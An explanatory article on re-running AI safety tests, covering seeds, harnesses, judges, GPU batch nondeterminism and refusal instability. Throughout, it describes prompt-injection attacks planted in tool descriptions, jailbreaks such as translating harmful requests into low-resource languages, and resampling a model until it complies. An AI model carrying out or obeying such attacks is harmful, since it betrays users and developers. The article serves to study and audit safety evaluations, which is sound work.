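# Re-running AI safety tests: seeds, harnesses and what a pass shows

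## The basic ideas of seeds, harnesses and re-runs

A safety test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a fixed set of cases that a tester gives the system to see whether it refuses, complies or can be misused. Developers run these tests before they release a model, researchers run them to compare models and defences, and outside assessors run them to check developers' claims. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a database, on its own to finish a job.

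A test score depends on the system being tested, but also on chance and the testing code. To check whether a score holds, an outsider has to run the test again under known conditions. Consistent practices for making this possible are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute, that invited comments on its draft guidance until 31 March 2026.

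### What a test is made of

Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, is a good running example because Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran one part of it repeatedly with almost no changes. That part has 400 cases, made up of ten agent roles with forty attacker tools each. In each case, the agent plays a role, such as financial analyst or medical adviser, and receives a task, two harmless tools and a third tool added by an attacker. The third tool's description contains an instruction to the agent, and the test measures how often the agent obeys it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

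The *harness* is the code that builds each prompt, calls the model, runs its tools, and records and scores the result. In the example, it lists the three tools, sends the list to the agent with the task, carries out the agent's calls and saves the transcript. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI for corporate cyber defence, requires the harness to make every action of an agent "observable and reproducible from the recorded run alone".

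A *judge* then turns each transcript into a *verdict*, the outcome for one case. The judge in the example is a simple rule. The attacker's tool is a simulation that returns a text stating the attacker's goal, so the judge searches the transcript for that text and records 1 (attack succeeded) if it is there and 0 if it is not. The *attack success rate* is the average of the verdicts. With n cases and y(c) for the verdict on case c:

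attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ y(c)

In one run, the attack worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, in 118 of the 400 cases (29.5%).

Judging is harder when the system produces free text instead of tool calls. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreaks (attacks meant to get past a model's refusals) on three open models. One attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model told to also consider how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor anything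 harmful. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is wrong. A fair comparison needs both judges to score the same saved answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that the system under test must never grade itself.

The number of attempts per case also matters, because many tests count a case as a success if any one of several answers succeeds. In the same study, Llama 2, an older Meta model, produced no successes on the 50 requests in their plain wording. When the researchers put each unchanged request to it 100 times, the language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes.

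### Seeds, temperature and the configuration

Llama 2 could answer the same request differently because its text is generated partly by chance. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects this choice. At 0 the software picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it draws from several candidates and sometimes picks a less probable one. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

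Computers make such draws with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence of choices. Harnesses also make random choices, and a carefully built one takes all of them from a recorded seed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, uses a single seed for every random step of its harness, from assigning names to resampling the results.

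Other random choices enter a test unintentionally. The harness of Agent Security Bench collects the names of the agent's tools in a Python set, a data structure with no fixed order. Python arranges the set according to a *hash seed*, which it picks at random each time the program starts unless the user has set one. The hash seed therefore determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on a case in which the agent is a psychological counsellor and the attacker's tool is called DiagnosisManipulation. The task, tools, planted instruction and server were the same both times, but the attack failed under one hash seed and succeeded under the other.

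Across the whole test, 59 of the 400 verdicts differed between those two seeds. The *changed-verdict share* is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs, here just under 15%. The *floor* is the changed-verdict share between two runs with nothing altered. It was zero in this experiment, since repeating each run with the same seed gave the same 400 verdicts. The researchers had set up their server carefully to get that result. On a provider's servers, outputs can vary even at temperature 0, for instance because the provider processes many users' requests in batches.

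A run's *configuration* is everything the tester holds fixed: the model version, settings, safeguards, harness, seeds, cases, judge and number of attempts. The *run record* is the file that lists all of it. Official guidance calls for much the same information under other names. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, nine countries and the European Union), uses "test items" for cases and "inference settings" for temperature and similar settings. It warns that badly organised runs lead to conclusions that third parties cannot properly verify. It does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards, where an attacker's luck matters most.

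### Four ways to check someone else's test

An outsider who receives a developer's test, with its cases, code, record and stored outputs, can do four different things with it.

| Check | What the outsider does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Applies a judge to the stored outputs, without running the model | Do the verdicts follow from what the system did? |
| Replay | Runs the recorded configuration again, seeds included | Does this configuration give the reported result? |
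| Fresh-seed run | Runs the same cases with newly drawn seeds | Does the result survive a change of luck? |
| New attacks | Brings cases or methods that the developer did not use | Does the system resist more than the listed cases? |

Re-scoring needs the least computing, because no model has to run again, but it can still overturn a result. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, Shaw (2026) scored stored transcripts of 258 attacks on agents under two rules. The first, a faulty rule that Shaw had found in an existing test, counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use. Legitimate work often needs that tool too, so the rule would also flag an agent that queried a database because its user asked it to. Shaw's corrected rule also checked what the agent did with the tool, such as which address it sent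 an email to. The measured attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, and 53 of the 258 verdicts changed. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a test of the software around agents, comes with run records detailed enough for a reader to recompute every table in the paper in the same way.

Replaying a test requires more than recomputing its results from stored transcripts, because the outsider must have the same model and control over its settings. *AgentFairBench* distinguishes between the two. An outsider can recompute its published figures byte for byte from the stored transcripts but cannot collect the model's decisions again with the same exactness, because the providers' software, as the testers used it, accepted neither a temperature nor a seed.

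A successful replay confirms the result of only one random draw. In the running example, the two seeds each replay perfectly but disagree on 59 cases, so an auditor who repeated either run would find no problem. Bounite and Iklassov's main complaint about current practice is that fixing the seed makes runs identical and so hides how much the seed matters. An auditor needs a run with a fresh seed to see that effect.

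Sometimes the outsider has only a publication and must rebuild the test before running it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code, eight of them from the papers' text alone, and ran each under settings as close to the original as they could. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with individual results up to 16 points lower and 20 points higher. These gaps are hard to interpret because they may come from the rebuilt code, the judge, an undocumented setting or luck in the original run. The procedure also favoured higher success rates, since a rebuilt attack that fell more than ten points short got another round of repair and one that overshot did not. An auditor who gets the developer's code and seeds avoids most of this guesswork.

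The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment in a way that fits these four checks well. *Confirmatory* assessments examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. *Robustness* assessments test the safety claim with methods the outsider chooses, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Re-scoring, replays and fresh-seed runs are confirmatory because they use the developer's cases to check whether the test was sound. New attacks are robustness assessments because they check whether the claim holds under other methods. Even a sound test can use attacks so weak that a more inventive attacker would get through.

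Assessors can confirm a test result without running the test themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment for that, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, and it changed the procedure after their comments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this kind of review cannot catch errors in the code that appear only when somebody runs the test.

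### Why verification needs a seeded harness

Errors of that sort can be large. In the test that Shaw audited, the harness planted the attacker's text only if a certain field in the case description exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, yet the harness counted all 43. Re-scoring the results could not fix this, because the agent had never read the missing texts, and simply replaying the test would have repeated the error. Outsiders can find such an error if they can run the harness and check what the agent received in each case. Shaw built a corrected harness, and an open model with a previously reported attack success rate of 62.8% scored 0% on it, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases.

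The audited test had also kept only percentages, with no record of single cases. Its statistics were worked out from counts reconstructed from rounded percentages, and its headline p-value (the standard measure of how easily chance alone could produce a result) was never calculated. When only percentages survive, a reader can't tell careless work from invented results. With seeds and stored outputs, someone who invents a result also has to invent 400 transcripts, and on a server with a floor of zero, one replayed case that comes out differently is enough to raise suspicion. A floor above zero makes forgery harder to detect, because genuine cases can also come out differently.

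Selective reporting is harder to catch, because every number in the report may be genuine. An evaluator who wants a good result can run the test under twenty seeds and publish only the best run with its seed, and the replay will match. Bounite and Iklassov therefore assume that an interested party may have picked the seed. They recommend that the evaluator take the random values from a public source, or commit to them before the runs by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, did something similar in an experiment unrelated to safety. Panossian sealed the full analysis plan with a timestamp on 4 August 2026, and only then took sixteen random bits from a public beacon, a NIST service that publishes fresh random numbers, to assign the treatments. The plan also fixed the number of model calls at 320 and left the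 scoring to a program with no language model in it. The result went against the hypothesis, and Panossian published it with the data.

Seeds also help to separate a real change from chance. One of the defences in Agent Security Bench repeats the user's task after every tool result as a reminder to the agent. This defence lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 under another. Two runs without any defence differed by up to 5 points when only the seed changed, so a single pair of runs could not show whether the defence had any effect. It probably did, since Bounite and Iklassov averaged many runs, used a test they had fixed in advance, and confirmed a decrease, which they estimated at 4.8 points.

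The same reasoning applies when a developer repairs a fault and wants to show that the repair works. *SoK* proposes an automatic check on every new version of a system, which would block the release if, say, a risk measure rose by more than two points. In the running example, a new hash seed alone could trigger this check or hide a real deterioration. Testing the old and new versions on the same cases with the same seeds removes that source of noise and shows which verdicts changed. Testing with new seeds then shows whether the repair holds beyond the draw the developer used to tune it.

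The stored outputs also show how a repair works, which the rate alone does not. Another defence in Agent Security Bench wraps the task in a warning about planted instructions. On the agent it helped most, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with the agent making no tool call. The harness counts these as failed attacks, but the user's task presumably went undone as well.

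## Why the same seed can still give different answers

A seed reproduces only the random draws. The answer also depends on the probabilities used with those draws, which can shift slightly between runs even when the tester has changed nothing. This can undermine replays of a test and comparisons of two versions of a system on the same seeds, since both rely on a recorded seed reproducing the recorded run.

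### From scores to a token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, use the example of a customer-support agent that is about to choose a tool. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. In their simplified version there are only four candidates: looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, where s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

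probability of token i = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so looking up the order covers the range from 0 to 0.637, escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. It then takes the next number from the pseudorandom generator and picks the token whose range contains it. If the number is 0.70, the agent escalates the case.

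The seed fixes the 0.70 and every number drawn after it, but the scores and the temperature set the boundaries between the stretches. At a temperature of 0.5, the first stretch runs up to 0.869, so the same 0.70 falls inside it and the agent looks up the order instead. A new model version or a reworded prompt also moves the boundaries. So does a tiny error in the scores, but this matters only when a draw falls right beside a boundary.

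Sampling with the same seed is exactly repeatable if the model always gives the same scores for the same text. Two copies of a model that have the same text so far then compute the same probabilities, get the same random draw and pick the same token, so their text still matches at the next step. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script for trying this with two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, at temperature 0.8. However, the servers that people actually use often give different scores for the same text.

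### The separate seeds in one test

Token sampling is only one of the places where a test uses chance, and each place may have a seed of its own.

| Random choice | Where the tester sets the seed | What a different seed can change |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | In the software that runs the model, for the whole program or per request | The wording of an answer, or the tool an agent calls |
| Order of Python sets | In the variable PYTHONHASHSEED, before the harness starts | The order in which an agent sees its tools |
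| Selection and order of cases | In the harness | Which cases count towards the score |
| Attack generator | In the program that writes the cases | The attacks themselves |
| Judge | In the software that runs the judge | The verdict on an unchanged answer |

*DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that checks agents' actions, used one seed (20260701) for training and another (20260716) to draw the subset of test cases. An outsider who had only the training seed could rebuild the filter but test it on different cases.

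The same seed can produce different test cases if the code uses its random numbers in a different order. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screen for designs made with AI agents, comes with a table of its seeds. One of its attack generators takes all its random numbers from a single stream, working through three categories of attack in turn and alternating between attacks and control cases. Reordering the categories changes the cases, because each category then receives numbers that previously went to another. The run record therefore needs to include the order as well as the seed.

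Default settings can also mislead a tester. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, uses a sampling seed of 0 unless the user chooses another, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. A tester who restarts everything five times to see how much the answers vary will repeat the same token draws each time, but the order of the tools may change if Python's hash seed is unset. Setting vLLM's seed does not fix the tool order, because it covers three other random generators but not Python's hashing.

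When the judge is a language model, testers often run it at temperature 0 to keep chance out of the scoring, as *BioFirewall* did in three of its experiments. That removes the random draw, but the judge's verdict on the same answer can still vary between runs, for the same reason that the tested model's answers can.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

At temperature 0 the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. This step uses no random numbers, so the seed has no effect on it, yet the answers of hosted models still vary.

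The explanation starts with how computers add. Nearly all of a model's arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. The standard illustration appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati published in September 2025:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

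0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Python stores numbers like this to about 16 significant digits, and adding 0.1 would change the 22nd, so the computer rounds the first sum back to 1e20. Subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

The same effect occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 shuffled orders. The true sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

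A model's scores are the result of many such additions, so a different order usually shifts them a little. This changes the chosen token only if the top two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often that happens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They ran the same texts one at a time, did so again, and then ran them together in a batch of 32. The first two runs agreed on all 32,640 next-token choices. Batching changed 62 of them (0.19%), all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

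The effect of batching depended heavily on numerical precision. In tests on one type of chip, batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running models, and 45 in float16, which keeps three more binary digits. It changed none in 32-bit arithmetic, but that takes roughly twice the memory and computation of the 16-bit formats.

### From a busy server to a different answer

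Batching changes the order of addition because of how graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, divide work among their many cores. If a GPU has 500 long sums to do, each core can take a whole sum. If it has only one, giving the whole sum to one core would leave almost all the others idle, so the program splits the sum into pieces, gives each core a piece and adds up the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they add the numbers in different orders and so round differently.

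On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. Requests can also join and leave the batch while the model is writing, so the batch size may change during a single answer without the user seeing it. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that changing load is the main reason almost all hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0, and that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

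The variation can also disappear at some input lengths and batch sizes. In a further experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, inputs of 512 tokens gave the same scores at every batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 also changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. An auditor who checks a server's repeatability at only one input length can therefore miss variation that affects the rest of the test.

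Even if only 0.19% of token choices change, a 512-token answer would have about a 62% chance of containing at least one change, assuming the changes are independent. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one change can alter everything after it.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *LLM-42*. They collected 512-token answers to 350 requests, processed one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second so that the server batched them. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most never matched again for more than a token or so at a time.

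A changed token may only alter a chatbot's wording, but an agent may call a different tool and get a different reply to work from. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects active customers in one run and both active and pending customers in another. Many changed tokens don't change the safety verdict, and only experiments on the verdicts themselves can show how many do.

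### Why the usual explanation is mostly wrong

Many programmers used to think this happened because GPU cores run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, and so add up their numbers in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison believed this too, until he read the Thinking Machines Lab article, as he reports in a short blog post of the same name, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025).

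The account is right that order matters, but a model's forward pass, the computation that turns text into scores, hardly ever uses the *atomic add* it describes, in which cores add their results to a shared total as soon as each is ready. Large batches give each core enough separate work, and when cores do share a sum, the program combines their subtotals in a fixed order. Some training operations do use atomic adds, which may have helped the explanation spread.

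Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same result each time, down to the last bit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's solo runs were also identical, and Gond and colleagues found no atomic adds in the forward pass.

Auditors can control batch size, but not which core finishes first. The simplest way to control it is to run one request at a time. Bounite and Iklassov did this to get their floor of zero, and switched off two server shortcuts, one that reuses earlier work and one that splits up long prompts. Each run of 400 cases took between 0.5 and 2.4 GPU-hours, which is practical for a test of that size but far too slow for a public service.

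### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The other method is to rewrite the GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. Thinking Machines Lab did this for vLLM. The hardest part was attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text. An ordinary GPU program might divide 1,000 earlier positions into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, but into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The rewritten program always uses pieces of 256, so it divides the 1,000 positions into three full pieces and one of 232.

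The company tested the rewritten programs against the ordinary ones by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens generated each time. The ordinary programs produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 texts. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. With the rewritten programs, all 1,000 texts were identical.

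The most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random from the thousand would match word for word less than 8% of the time. An auditor who required identical text would reject nearly every honest replay on such a server. But Queens is part of New York City, so most judges would probably treat the two versions alike. The experiment used one harmless prompt and one model. It shows that batch size can account for all the variation in a case like this, but gives little evidence of how often a safety verdict would change.

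### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab also timed the fix on a smaller model. Its server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary programs, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some work on attention. LMSYS is an organisation that helps develop SGLang, another open-source program for running models. Its article *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives the slowdown from 26 to 42 seconds as 61.5%, and reports an average slowdown of only 34.35% after LMSYS built on the company's work.

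| Measurement | Workload | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 61.5% |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each way | 24–46%, average 34.35% |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads | about 32–56% |

The first two rows measure different things. LMSYS used a different program and much longer texts, and its average leaves out a third version of the attention software, which was 45–55% slower. Thinking Machines Lab had also not seriously tried to improve speed. The third row comes from researchers with a competing method, who reported 24–36% fewer tokens per second. That is somewhat worse than LMSYS's own figures when converted into extra time.

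The competing method, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. The server runs this check only on requests marked as needing exact repetition. In SGLang's deterministic mode, a single such request slowed down all eleven requests in a batch, cutting output by 56%. With LLM-42, the loss was about 3%. A provider could therefore offer auditors exact replays with little slowdown for other users, although the researchers had tried the method on only one 8-billion-parameter model.

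Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried retraining models to make near-ties rarer. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The drawback for an audit is that the retrained model is no longer the one the developer wants to release.

### A seed for each request

Batch-invariant programs are enough to make runs repeat exactly at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the random draws also have to match. Ordinary sampling software draws random numbers for the whole batch from one stream, so the numbers a request gets depend on how many other requests share the stream.

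SGLang gives each request its own seed. A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output, uses the seed to produce a random-looking number for every candidate token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature, adds the token's number, and picks the token with the highest total. The added numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, added numbers of −0.4, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would raise "escalate" from 1.35 to 2.45 and lower "look up" from 2.5 to 2.1, so the agent would escalate the case.

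Getting the same answer from the same seed requires batch-invariant programs, because the seed fixes the random numbers added to the scores but not the scores themselves. SGLang also had to change how it reads long prompts. It processes them in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, so if two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk holds all of one and 2,192 tokens of the other. The length of the first prompt therefore determines where the second is cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. LMSYS repeated several kinds of request 50 times each. The ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one in every test. With a fixed seed and deterministic mode, an auditor can replay a single disputed case without running the other 399.

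### What a tester can hold fixed

When LMSYS published its results in 2025, the deterministic mode worked only on one or two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Many of the largest models are of this type. Support has grown since. According to vLLM's older documentation, a model running as an online service could not give repeatable results, but according to the current documentation it can if it uses batch-invariant programs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists several mixture-of-experts models as tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, though it still describes the feature as beta and requires fairly recent Nvidia GPUs.

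Even so, vLLM's developers promise repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same version of the program. Bounite and Iklassov found that matching both may not be enough. They started two copies of a server with identical settings and the same seed, and the copies disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts on InjecAgent, another test of attacks on agents. Each copy reproduced its own verdicts exactly. One copy had compiled its code afresh, while the other had loaded it from a cache. The researchers suspect that this led to different rounding, but they did not check. They relied on running one request at a time, so we don't know whether batch-invariant programs would have removed the disagreement. An auditor who sets up a new server should run part of the test on both the old and the new one before blaming a changed verdict on the model.

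Testers can replay a run exactly on servers they control, though it takes perhaps a third to a half more time. Testers who reach the model through its provider usually cannot control the batch, the hardware or the program version.

An exact replay also doesn't make the verdict right. Batch-invariant programs use one order of addition out of many, and the result is no more correct than the others. Suppose a model's first token in reply to a harmful request is nearly tied between refusing and complying. On a deterministic server, the model will always refuse or always comply, and the auditor's replay will match the developer's run. On the ordinary servers behind the released product, it might refuse some users and help others. If the tester saves the top two scores for each token along with the output, an auditor can find these near-ties and rerun those cases under different batch sizes.

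## Experiments that change only the seed, the order or the harness

A changed token matters to a safety test only if it changes a verdict. To find out how often that happens, researchers rerun a whole test with one change that should not matter and compare the verdicts case by case. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this for chatbot refusals, and Bounite and Iklassov did it for attacks on agents.

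### Twenty answers to every harmful request

Larsen gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak added. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in all. A language-model judge then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance.

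To measure how much the labels vary, Larsen defines a stability index. If n(c) of the N answers to a request have the label c, then

stability index = max n(c) / N

The index is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted text received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The *flip rate* is a cruder measure. It is the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label. One odd answer in 20 is enough for a flip, so adding runs can raise the flip rate but never lower it. The changed-verdict share is based on only two runs, so it is not interchangeable with the flip rate.

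| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Across all 20 answers | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests flipped at least once in 20 answers, but only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable. In most flips, a few answers differed from a clear majority. At temperature 0, where the seed doesn't affect which token is chosen, 5% to 12% of requests still flipped. Larsen processed the requests in batches of 32 without deterministic settings, so rounding probably changed some of these answers, and the judge accounts for other flips.

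Qwen 3 8B refused most often and also flipped most often, while Gemma 3 12B refused least and flipped least. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can refuse often and still be inconsistent. Lower average compliance does not guarantee more stable labels either. Across the models, compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, where the labels were least stable. Larsen suspects that the models wrote less coherent text at that setting, which the judge could not count as help.

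Some flips are only between a refusal and a partial answer, which many tests would not distinguish. Larsen therefore rescored the answers with two labels instead of three. The average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. A developer who chooses the second rule can more than halve the reported flip rate without changing the model.

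The topic of the request made a large difference. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the experiment and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, against 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The exact percentages are doubtful, because these categories alone contain more unstable requests than the paper's total for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it analyses most closely. But it makes sense that copyright requests were less stable, because a model's training may not clearly separate harmful ones from harmless ones. If so, the overall flip rate depends heavily on how many such requests a test includes.

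### Flips that come from the judge

The table uses labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Larsen also had a larger Llama model label the answers from two of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 27.3% with the Claude judge and 32% with the Llama judge. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labeled. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labeled an answer a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it partial help.

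If only the answers that the judges labelled the same way count, the flip rate for these two models drops from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against blaming the judges for this difference. Judges disagree most about borderline answers, and an inconsistent model produces many of those, so the filter also removes real changes in the model's behaviour.

Another check better isolates the judge's effect on the labels. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical answers to each of 643 of the 876 requests, so any difference between the labels for those answers must come from the judge. The Claude judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of the 643. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them (5.8%).

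At least 9 of the 81 flips of Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0 therefore come from the judge alone. The true number could be much higher, about 51 if the judge's verdicts varied at the same rate on all 876 requests, but nobody knows whether that rate holds for requests whose answers varied. Larsen left the Claude judge at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its verdicts less consistent. He could not run the check on the other two models.

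An auditor can repeat this check on any test that uses a language model as judge by sending some of the stored answers to the judge several times. The auditor does not need access to the tested model.

### What a single answer shows

Many safety tests take one answer per request. Larsen estimated that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B would get the same label as the majority of all 20 answers to that request 92.5% of the time. This equals the average stability index, because if 11 of 20 answers have the majority label, both the index and the chance that a randomly picked answer has that label are 11/20.

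| Answers per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

The first four columns show agreement with the majority of the five answers at that temperature, and the last shows agreement with the majority of all 20. In the pooled comparison, agreement reached 97.8% with ten answers per request. Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher temperatures.

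These figures are somewhat too favourable, because the answers being checked also helped to form the majority. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, an answer picked at random from a set of five will match that set's majority about 69% of the time, while a sixth answer would match it only half the time.

The majority answer is also a questionable standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies 3 times, a single refusal counts as correct by that standard, although a user who keeps asking will get help. Larsen found that in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 answers complied. In half of those, an attacker could expect to get a compliant answer within about two tries. The 454 include requests the models answered nearly every time, so the two-try figure is a poor guide to the requests they usually refuse.

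### The same average from different attacks

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open agents, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench. Their server handled one request at a time, and repeating a run with the same hash seed changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents, so any difference in verdicts between two hash seeds came from the seed.

| Agent | Verdicts that differ between two hash seeds (average) | Range of attack success rate across seeds | Success rate, tools in reverse alphabetical order | Success rate, tools in alphabetical order |
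|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 points | 29.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 points | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 points | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 points | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 points | 18.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 points | 11.0% | 9.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, up to 17% of the verdicts differed between two seeds, but the attack success rate never moved by more than 5 points because some attacks started to succeed while others stopped. Two seeds gave Gemma-3-27B the same success rate, 8.2% or 33 attacks, although 28 verdicts differed. Nineteen attacks succeeded in both runs, and another 14 succeeded in each run but not in the other. A developer who used either run as a list of weaknesses to repair would miss the 14 that only the other run found.

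Running more seeds exposes more such cases. Over five seeds, 27.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed at least once, nearly twice the average for two seeds.

An error of five points is large compared with the effects that such tests measure. The paper that introduced Agent Security Bench reports 39 effects, one for each of its three prompt-based defences on each of thirteen models, and gives each as a single number with no seed. Bounite and Iklassov count 32 that are no larger than 5 points. The five-point error comes from different models, so the comparison does not prove that any particular effect is spurious.

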